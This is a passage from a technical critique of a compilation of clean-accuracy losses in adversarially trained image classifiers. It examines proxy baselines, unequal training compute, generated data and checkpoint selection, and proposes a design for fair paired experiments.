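| Baseline | Baseline clean accuracy | Drop in points | Errors relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
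| RobustBench reference, WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 1.10 | 1.2 times |
| WRN-40-8, the likely proxy | 95.34% | 1.66 | 1.4 times |
| WRN-28-10 in VanillaBench | 96.0% | 2.32 | 1.6 times |
| WRN-28-10 trained with cutout, 2017 | 96.92% | 3.24 | 2.1 times |
| Median classifier | 98.90% | 5.22 | 5.7 times |
| Best classifier | 99.50% | 5.82 | 12.6 times |

Bunzel notes that the WRN-94-16 has no published normal accuracy but doesn't name the network used as a proxy. It is probably the WRN-40-8, which is also the proxy for the WRN-70-16. The WRN-40-8's 95.34% comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which introduced the WRN architecture.

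The WRN-40-8 is an odd proxy because it was not one of the paper's best networks. It misclassified 4.66% of the test images, while a WRN-28-10 with about as many parameters misclassified 4.17%. Accuracy had stopped improving with depth at that size. VanillaBench therefore sets a lower baseline accuracy for the large WRN-70-16 than for the much smaller WRN-28-10, which makes the largest networks appear to lose less accuracy.

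Both baselines also date from a time when training recipes were weaker. Zagoruyko and Komodakis augmented their CIFAR-10 images only with flips and crops. *Training wide residual networks for deployment using a single bit* (2018) cites a WRN-28-10 from 2017 that was trained with cutout as well and had an error rate of 3.08%. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a normally trained WRN-94-16, so its actual drop in clean accuracy is unknown.

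### Defences that distort the CIFAR-10 averages

RobustBench accepts defences other than adversarial training, some of which perform very poorly, but VanillaBench treats every CIFAR-10 entry as an adversarially trained model. The largest loss in the compilation, 54.77 points, is for a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy. Its developers wanted mathematically provable robustness, which they could guarantee for 32.24% of test images. Bunzel cites the 54.77 points as a sign that some models lose more clean accuracy than the robust accuracy they retain. That is true of this network but is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial training.

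Without the certified network, the mean loss against the best classifier falls from 12.01 to about 11.6 points. Five other entries have robust accuracies between 0% and 7.40%. Removing them too leaves the mean at about 11.6, because their clean accuracies are close to the average.

The certified network has a larger effect on the averages for single years. According to Bunzel, mean clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.99% for 2019 models to 84.56% for 2020 models, but the 2020 mean would have been 86.22% without the certified network. The later drop, from 93.16% in 2023 to 91.42% in 2024, comes from a change in the mix of models. All four 2023 entries used generated images, while three of the ten 2024 entries had no added images.

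Some of the smallest losses are equally misleading. Among CIFAR-10 models with an exact architecture match, the smallest loss is 2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy against a baseline of 93.02%, but its robust accuracy is only 1.35%. Among these models, the smallest loss for a network with substantial robustness is 2.31 points, for the 2023 WRN-28-10, which has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy.

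The two mixtures of a normal and a robust network also count as robust models. One of them, adaptive smoothing, comes closest to the best classifier, at 4.27 points below it. (Bunzel attributes this figure to *MixedNUTS*, which is 4.31 points below.) Adaptive smoothing is only 0.11 points below the WRN-40-8 proxy.

The mixtures also make the top ten's gap in clean accuracy look smaller. So does the neural ODE, which is in the top ten because Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy even where RobustBench records a lower figure from a stronger test. If models are ranked by the lower figures and the mixtures are excluded, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best classifier by an average of 6.93 points instead of 5.85.

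This ranking also puts a different model first than Bunzel does. Bunzel names a WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, a filtering step added to an already trained network, as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28% robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

### Proxy baselines

Of the 184 models with an architecture baseline, 94 have only a proxy, and all 94 are on the CIFAR leaderboards. On CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget, proxies account for 55 of 96 matches. Bunzel argues that they don't systematically bias the result, because the mean loss is similar with them (7.59 points) and without them (7.92). But similar averages don't show whether the proxies are accurate, because the exact matches are mostly for WRN-28-10s and smaller networks, while the proxies cover most of the larger ones. The averages could agree because the proxies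 are too high and the larger networks actually lose less clean accuracy, or because the proxies are too low and the larger networks lose more.

The choice of proxy baseline can determine whether an ℓ2 model appears to lose clean accuracy. Three WRN-70-16s, with clean accuracies of 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%, exceed their 95.34% proxy by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.17 points. Bunzel's discussion counts only one ℓ2 model above its baseline, although the paper reports the 0.17-point lead elsewhere. All three would fall below the 96.0% that VanillaBench lists for the smaller WRN-28-10. Nobody has measured the baseline clean accuracy of a WRN-70-16 with standard training, so these results don't establish whether adversarial training at this budget lowers it.

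Bunzel classes all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, but several are not, including those for the networks with a convolutional stem and for *MixedNUTS*, which combines two networks.

### The "no extra data" baselines

Many of the best normal classifiers were pretrained on huge outside datasets, so Bunzel calculated a second set of baselines meant to exclude them. The best accuracy did not change on any dataset.

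The filter evidently failed, at least on ImageNet. Bunzel credits the 91.00% record to CoCa, a 2022 model that learns from images paired with captions, which ImageNet doesn't have. The median of the ten best models is 89.85% in both versions, so the filter probably removed none of them. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered the median from 98.90% to 98.70%, so it must have removed some entries, but the 99.50% record stayed.

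Bunzel warns that the filter relies on the website's own labels, which may miss some cases of extra data. The "no extra data" figures were meant to be the fairer comparison for robust models trained only on the benchmark's images, but the losses of 12.01 and 17.88 points combine the effects of adversarial training, architecture and outside data.

The year-matched baseline has a smaller fault. It lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported 95.83% for their WRN-28-10 in 2016. This affects only Mądry's network, the single entry from 2018. Its accuracy loss should be at least 8.69 points, not 6.43.

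### The ImageNet model that beats its baseline

Bunzel reports that one robust ImageNet model exceeds its architecture-matched baseline by 0.39 points but doesn't name the model, which is almost certainly the undefended ResNet-50.

The ImageNet table by Croce and colleagues has 30 rows, the last of which is a normally trained reference model with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy. VanillaBench reports 30 robust models with a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, which is exactly the mean of all 30 rows, including the reference model. The mean for the 29 defended models is 73.01%. The yearly averages fit the 29 defended models, presumably because the reference model has no publication year.

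VanillaBench takes its ResNet-50 baseline from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, which lists 76.13% for the original weights. Bunzel's largest ImageNet loss, 20.51 points, is the difference between 76.13% and the 55.62% of Wong's fast-trained ResNet-50, which confirms that this is the baseline in use. The model that supposedly beats the baseline, at 76.52%, is therefore also a normal ResNet-50, probably the same one. Its 0.39-point lead is well within the sampling noise.

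Singh's ViT-B with a convolutional stem, at 76.30% clean accuracy, would also be 0.39 points above its baseline if it were compared with PyTorch's ViT-B/32, a transformer that cuts images into larger patches and is listed at 75.91%. But Bunzel counts only one ImageNet model above its baseline, and the undefended ResNet-50 already accounts for it. Against the usual ViT-B/16, at 81.07%, Singh's network loses 4.77 points.

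Excluding the undefended network raises the mean loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet from 17.88 to 17.99 points against the best classifier, and from 8.52 to about 8.8 points against the matched architecture. Bunzel also wrongly attributes the smallest loss against a median baseline, 1.02 points, to Singh's ConvNeXt-B. That network has 75.90% clean accuracy and loses 6.60 points. The 1.02-point figure fits *MixedNUTS*, which has 81.48% clean accuracy.

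Several figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, although the mean is 87.49%. The same caption gives the median of the ten best ImageNet classifiers as 93.58%, which is higher than the best classifier in the tables. The means in the tables agree with the leaderboard entries, so the captions are less reliable.

### Matched losses that hold up

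The paired ImageNet drops from Salman and colleagues provide a check on the architecture-matched method. The table lists them beside the losses measured against PyTorch's figures and adds three networks from Liu and colleagues that have no paired result here. Clean and robust accuracies come from Croce and colleagues.

| Network | Robust model's clean accuracy | PyTorch baseline | Matched loss | Paired drop | Robust accuracy |
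|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Salman | 52.92% | 69.76% | 16.84 | 17.30 | 25.32% |
| ResNet-50, Salman | 64.02% | 76.13% | 12.11 | 11.94 | 34.96% |
| WRN-50-2, Salman | 68.46% | 78.47% | 10.01 | 8.56 | 38.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B, Liu | 76.02% | 84.06% | 8.04 | – | 55.82% |
| Swin-B, Liu | 76.16% | 83.58% | 7.42 | – | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Liu | 78.02% | 84.41% | 6.39 | – | 58.48% |

For the first two networks, the outside baseline gives nearly the same drop as the paired experiment. For the WRN-50-2, it overstates the drop by 1.45 points because PyTorch's network is more accurate than the one Salman and colleagues trained. An error of that size would still leave the modern networks with drops of roughly 5 to 10 points, in line with the paired drop of 5.76 points for ViT-B/16. The agreement depends on using PyTorch's original weights, as Bunzel did. A newer training recipe raises the normal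 ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.86%, which would add 4.73 points to its drop.

On CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-10 allows the most direct comparison because it needs no proxy. RobustBench has 16 entries with this architecture and more than 50% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is 2.31 to 9.54 points below the 96.0% baseline, with a mean gap of 6.86 points. All 16 used external or generated images, unlike the baseline.

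Bunzel's central finding, that robust models are less accurate than the best normal classifiers, holds after every correction. The claim that the trade-off is "substantially larger" than individual papers suggest has weaker support. The average matched loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.59 points, near the bottom of the 7 to 13 points already reported in early paired experiments. The loss is much larger only when robust models are compared with the best classifiers, most of which differ from them in more than robustness.

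## How unequal training budgets distort the gap

Many published drops in clean accuracy come from comparing networks with unequal training budgets. The robust network may have been trained with over a hundred times as much computation as its baseline, and on millions of extra images. For recent CIFAR-10 networks, most of these mismatches make the drop look too small. On ImageNet, they can make it look too small or too large. The measured drop for a ResNet-50 at 4/255 ranges from 8.7 to 16.8 points, depending on which published robust network is compared with which published baseline.

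### What an adversarial update costs

A normal update takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD with K steps adds K more of each to build the perturbation, so an adversarial update takes K + 1 of each. With ten steps, the usual number in recent CIFAR-10 recipes, an update takes about eleven times as much computation as a normal one. TRADES adds roughly one more forward and one more backward pass because its loss also includes the unaltered image.

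This count is somewhat too high. A backward pass computes the gradient for the weights and also carries a gradient back through the layers towards the pixels. Each of these takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and an attack step can skip the weight gradient. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a normal update takes three units and an attack step takes two. A ten-step adversarial update then takes 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as a normal update. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) puts the ratio at roughly ten, and omits confidence intervals because of the compute required.

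| Attack steps | Example | Cost by counting passes | Cost without weight gradients in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast adversarial training | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | Salman and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 times | 3 times |
| 7 | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 | Recent CIFAR-10 recipes | 11 times | 7.7 times |
| 30 | Xie and colleagues, 2018, ImageNet | 31 times | 21 times |

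Even careful paired experiments usually don't equalize training computation. Salman and colleagues trained every network for 90 epochs, so their robust networks used three to four times as much computation as the normal ones.

### Matching by epochs, compute or data

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), gives enough detail about the training schedule for a worked example. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, or about 19,000 updates, with ten PGD steps per update. The table compares this run with three possible normal runs at the same batch size, counting each forward and backward pair as one pass.

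| Run | Epochs | Updates | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 400 | 19,000 | 209,000 |
| Normal, matched by epochs | 400 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Normal, matched by compute | 4,400 | 209,000 | 209,000 |
| Normal, 200 epochs | 200 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Matching by epochs gives both networks the same number of weight updates, so it isolates the effect of the perturbations. Matching by compute shows what the same compute could have achieved without the attack. The last row represents a baseline from a model collection, trained with half as many updates as the adversarial run and less than a twentieth as many passes.

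A compute-matched baseline may not be the most accurate one, because a normal network could stop improving long before 4,400 epochs on 50,000 images, or start to overfit. A fair test would therefore try several training lengths up to the full budget and use held-out images to choose the best.

Matching by data means training both networks on the same images, and it can be combined with either of the other two. It matters here because Gowal and colleagues also trained their networks on generated images. With such images, an "epoch" no longer means one pass through the training set. In these papers, a CIFAR-10-equivalent epoch is 50,000 images from any source.

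*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) shows how far the measures can diverge. Its networks without extra images train for 100 epochs in batches of 128, and those with a million generated images train for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024. A comparison between the two would be equal in updates, at about 39,000 each, but the second schedule processes eight times as many images. Seven of every ten images in the longer schedule's CIFAR-10 batches are generated, so the network sees each real image about 240 times and each generated image about 28 times. A network on the shorter schedule sees each real image 100 times.

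The longest runs take much more compute. The WRN-28-10 that reached 92.44% clean accuracy with 20 million generated images was trained for 2,400 epochs with ten attack steps. Measured in passes, that equals 26,400 epochs of normal training, or 132 runs of 200 epochs each.

The free adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues comes closest to an equal-compute comparison on ImageNet, because it uses the same amount of compute as normal training. At 4/255, their ResNet-50 lost 3.93 more points of clean accuracy with free training than with two-step PGD training, which took about 3.5 times as long. This difference is a rough estimate of how much limiting adversarial training to the compute of normal training adds to the drop, since the two methods also build perturbations differently.

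### How much the baseline matters

For WRN-28-10, RobustBench's reference model has 94.78% clean accuracy, while Bunzel lists 96.00%. This 1.22-point difference matters little for an older robust network but a lot for a recent one, whose drop is smaller. A WRN-28-10 trained with PGD and no added images reaches 87.49%, which is 7.29 points below the lower baseline and 8.51 below the higher one. The recent network, at 92.44%, loses 2.34 or 3.56 points, so switching to the higher baseline increases its drop by half. Against the 2017 WRN-28-10 trained with cutout, which reaches 96.92%, its drop would be 4.48 points, almost twice the drop against RobustBench's baseline.

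ImageNet ResNet-50 baselines have improved even more. PyTorch's original weights have 76.13% accuracy, and its improved weights 80.86%. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reached 80.4% with a 600-epoch recipe. All three use the same architecture, so the gains come from training.

Robust ResNet-50s have improved too. Gowal and colleagues trained one without generated images for 200 epochs, using weight averaging and a smooth activation function. It reached 67.40% clean and 42.57% robust accuracy, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for the 2020 network of Salman and colleagues. The table gives the drop for each combination of robust network and baseline.

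| Normal ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Drop of the 2020 network (64.02%) | Drop of the 2021 network (67.40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, original weights | 76.13% | 12.11 | 8.73 |
| *ResNet strikes back* | 80.4% | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| PyTorch, improved weights | 80.86% | 16.84 | 13.46 |

Pairing the old robust network with an old baseline gives a drop of about 12 points, and pairing the newer network with a newer baseline gives about 13. Recipes for normal and adversarial training apparently improved clean accuracy by similar amounts. Only the mixed pairs suggest a large change in the drop, to either 8.73 or 16.84 points. The newer pair is still not a controlled comparison, because the two training recipes differ in length and augmentation. The newer robust network also classifies about 7.6 more images per hundred correctly under attack, so its 13-point drop comes with considerably more robustness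 than the 12-point drop did in 2020.

A baseline taken from a list can also be wrong. An earlier version of Bunzel's compilation showed a robust ResNet-18 beating its CIFAR-10 baseline by 21.08 points. Bunzel later corrected the baseline to 93.02%. One robust ResNet-18 on the leaderboard has 90.84% clean accuracy, exactly 21.08 points above the 69.76% that PyTorch lists for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so the old baseline was probably the ImageNet figure.

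### Schedule length

Stopping an adversarial run too soon can cost several points on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for two different lengths, with and without five million generated images:

| Epochs | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 64.79% | 40.04% |
| 100 | 5 million | 66.09% | 42.31% |
| 200 | None | 68.74% | 44.44% |
| 200 | 5 million | 68.78% | 45.30% |

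Without generated images, doubling ResNet-152's training from 100 to 200 epochs raised clean accuracy by 3.95 points and robust accuracy by 4.40. The 100-epoch network's drop in clean accuracy from any fixed baseline is therefore 3.95 points larger, although both networks have the same architecture and face the same attack. The 100-epoch ResNet-152 is even 2.61 points less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-50 trained for 200 epochs.

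Schedule length matters less for CIFAR-10 networks that already train for hundreds of epochs. Going from 400 to 800 epochs raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images by only 0.31 points. Short runs are therefore a bigger concern on ImageNet, where the compute needed for multi-step attacks encourages researchers to cut training short. The 15-epoch networks of Wong and colleagues are an extreme case.

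The opposite mismatch, a long adversarial run and a short normal one, makes the drop look too small. The size of this error depends on how much the baseline would gain from more training. Judging by the ResNet-50 baselines, it could be several points on ImageNet, although their newer recipes also changed things other than the schedule.

### Augmentation and regularisation

Using the same augmentation for both networks can favour the adversarially trained one. Gowal and colleagues note that cutout, mixup and learned augmentation policies reduce the errors of normally trained networks, while earlier studies had found that these techniques made adversarially trained networks no more robust than random flips and crops did. If both networks use only flips and crops, the normal network is less accurate than it could be, and the measured drop in clean accuracy is too small.

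Using full-strength augmentation for both networks from the first epoch can cause the opposite problem, because the researcher may then be measuring the drop with a poorly trained robust network. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained the transformer DeiT-S with strong augmentation from the start, it reached only about 4% robust accuracy, and they had to phase the augmentation in gradually.

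Regularisation sometimes differs within a single study. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses a weight decay of 0.0001 for normal training and 0.00001 for PGD training. The PGD network had considerably lower clean accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of fitting both clean and strongly attacked images with limited network capacity. The tenfold difference in weight decay may also have contributed. Pang and colleagues showed that weight decay has a large effect on robustness, but its effect on clean accuracy is less clear, so it is uncertain whether the difference widened or narrowed the gap.

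Adversarial training recipes now commonly use weight averaging and label smoothing, but many of the standard WRN baselines predate the widespread use of these techniques. Those baselines lack any clean accuracy the techniques would add to a normal network, so the drop again looks too small.

### Generated images and the missing control

When only the robust network trains on extra images, the gain from those images offsets part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The measured drop is too small by the amount the same images would have improved the normal network, which is hard to estimate. Gowal and colleagues cite a widespread belief that generated images are too uniform to train a normal classifier as well as real ones do, but that belief predates the best diffusion models. Wu and colleagues later found that a robust transformer trained only on generated images was as accurate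 on real test images as one that also used real images.

The direct test is to train the same network normally on the same mixture of real and generated images. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a control. The main experiments in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) compare adversarially trained networks with one another, as do those of Gowal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.

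The nearest substitute is a normal classifier that Gowal and colleagues used to label their generated images. It was trained on the original 50,000 images and has 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Their adversarially trained WRN-28-10, which used a million generated images, is 9.71 points less accurate, and their WRN-70-16, which used 100 million, is 6.94 points less accurate. The normal classifier was trained without the generated images or the long schedule, so both gaps would probably be larger if training were equal.

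This error is limited on CIFAR-10 because normally trained networks have few mistakes left to correct. A WRN-28-10 with 96.00% accuracy could gain at most 4 points from any data, and even the best classifiers are only 3.5 points more accurate. A gain of one point is more plausible than three, but even one point would increase the 92.44% network's drop from 3.56 to 4.56 points.

Generated images usually bring more computation with them. Sehwag and colleagues filled half of each batch with generated images and half with real ones, which doubled the training time. They compared the results with a published TRADES network of the same architecture, a WRN-34-10:

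| Added images | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| From StyleGAN | 86.0% | 52.5% |
| From a diffusion model | 87.0% | 60.6% |

Images from StyleGAN, an older image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, added 1.1 points of clean accuracy but no robustness. The diffusion images added 2.1 points of clean accuracy and 7.5 points of robustness. Extra computation alone evidently cannot explain the gain in robustness. It might explain up to about half of the gain in clean accuracy, since the network trained on StyleGAN images gained that much from less useful images.

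The ResNet-152 results show the same pattern. Generated images added 1.30 points of clean accuracy after 100 epochs but only 0.04 points after 200. Researchers who trained for only 100 epochs would have credited the images with an improvement that longer training on real images could also provide.

Some generators also bring in outside data. Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise a robust network's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes, from 51.56% to 60.95%. Their generator was trained on the full ImageNet, while the network it was compared with used neither that data nor generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and clean accuracy rose by only 2.06 points. Both papers trained their CIFAR-10 generators on CIFAR-10 alone, so those images add no outside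 data. But training a generator and producing millions of images also takes computation that the epoch counts leave out.

Extra data also affects large compilations. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models at the ℓ∞ budget use additional data, and asks whether their baselines should use it too. That figure excludes generated images, so the share of robust models trained on more images than their baselines is higher.

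### Pretraining and network size

Pretraining has the same effect as extra images when only the robust network gets it. Starting Huang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 from DINOv3 appears to reduce the drop in clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points against a fixed baseline. The proper baseline would be DINOv3 fine-tuned normally on ImageNet.

Comparing a robust network with a smaller normal one also makes the drop look too small. The robust WRN-50-2 of Salman and colleagues reaches 68.41%, which is 7.39 points below their normal ResNet-50 (75.80%) but 8.56 points below their normal WRN-50-2. The smaller baseline understates the drop by only 1.17 points, because that is all the normal network gained from the extra width. The robust network gained 4.55 points, so most of the apparent improvement is a real advantage of the wider network.

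The error can be larger on CIFAR-10. Comparing the wide, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with their simple, normally trained one would give a drop of 5.4 points instead of 7.9. The proxies in VanillaBench could cause a similar error.

### Choosing models by robust accuracy

Researchers usually select robust networks by their robustness and normal networks by their clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting, stopped each one early based on its robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, and kept the more robust of the two. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* follows the same procedure.

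This makes the drop larger than the training method requires. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, early stopping alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Gowal and colleagues note that their learning-rate schedule, which falls smoothly to zero, makes early stopping unnecessary, but that they kept it for consistency with earlier work.

The choice of image generator can matter more than the choice of checkpoint. When Gowal and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a WRN-28-10's training, StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points and robust accuracy by up to 3.73. Images from a diffusion model raised them by up to 2.05 and 6.29 points, respectively. They used the diffusion model for their main results, which makes sense when the goal is robustness, but its largest gain in clean accuracy was 1.40 points smaller than StyleGAN2's.

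The published network does lose this extra accuracy, and someone who needs maximum robustness may accept the loss. The loss is misleading only as an estimate of the smallest drop possible at a given level of robustness. Publishing results for several settings would show how much clean accuracy was given up for the last point or two of robustness.

### Why the ARES networks don't settle the question of architecture

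ARES, a robustness library from Liu's group, offers several ImageNet networks trained with the same perturbation budget and the same three-step attack. Their training differed in other ways, so differences in how much clean accuracy they lose may not be due to architecture alone. Reznik and colleagues report that the ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent, while the other three networks they used were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

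| Network | Parameters | Training | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | Shorter, stochastic gradient descent | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 300 epochs, AdamW | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 300 epochs, AdamW | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 300 epochs, AdamW | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ViT-B/16 has 3.7 points more clean accuracy than the ResNet-101. A longer training schedule could explain the whole difference, since doubling the epochs for Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-152 added 3.95 points. The ViT-B/16 also has almost twice as many parameters. Each accuracy is also uncertain by more than two points because the test sample has 1,000 images.

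Comparing each adversarially trained network with a normally trained one of the same architecture would not solve the problem. If the ResNet-101's adversarial run was too short, its measured accuracy drop would be too large even with a perfect baseline, and the effect of the short schedule would look like a weakness of convolutional networks.

ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, are easier to compare because they are about the same size and had similar training. Their clean accuracies differ by 0.9 points, which is well within the noise, so the ARES results give little reason to think that transformers lose less clean accuracy.

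### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

A fair paired experiment would train at least two normal networks for each robust one. All of them would start from the same weights, random or pretrained, and use the same architecture, real and generated images, and batch size. One normal network would get the same number of updates as the robust network, to isolate the effect of the perturbations. The other would get up to as much total computation as the robust network, stopping earlier if more training didn't help.

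The best learning rate, weight decay and augmentation differ between normal and adversarial training, so the two should not share identical settings. Giving each method the same number of tuning trials and publishing the chosen settings would be fairer. A second comparison with identical settings would show how much of the drop in clean accuracy depends on this tuning.

The researchers would also need to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance. Reporting results for both the final and selected checkpoints would show how much clean accuracy the selection gave up. Each network should be trained several times from different random starts and tested on the same images as the others. Training the robust network with several different weights on robustness would give a curve of clean against robust accuracy instead of a single drop.

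Most of these controls take much less compute than the adversarial runs. Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch on four GPUs for their CIFAR experiments, so a 400-epoch adversarial run takes about 53 GPU-hours. A normal run with the same number of updates should take about 5, based on the number of passes through the network. A 100-epoch ImageNet run takes about 133 GPU-hours with three attack steps, and a normal one should take about 33. The whole project used an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

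Bunzel recommends training the missing normal versions of WRN-70-16 and WRN-94-16 and testing all baselines under one protocol. Gowal and colleagues trained the robust version of WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs in six hours on 32 TPU cores (Google's chips for training neural networks). A normal run of the same length on the same hardware should take less than an hour.
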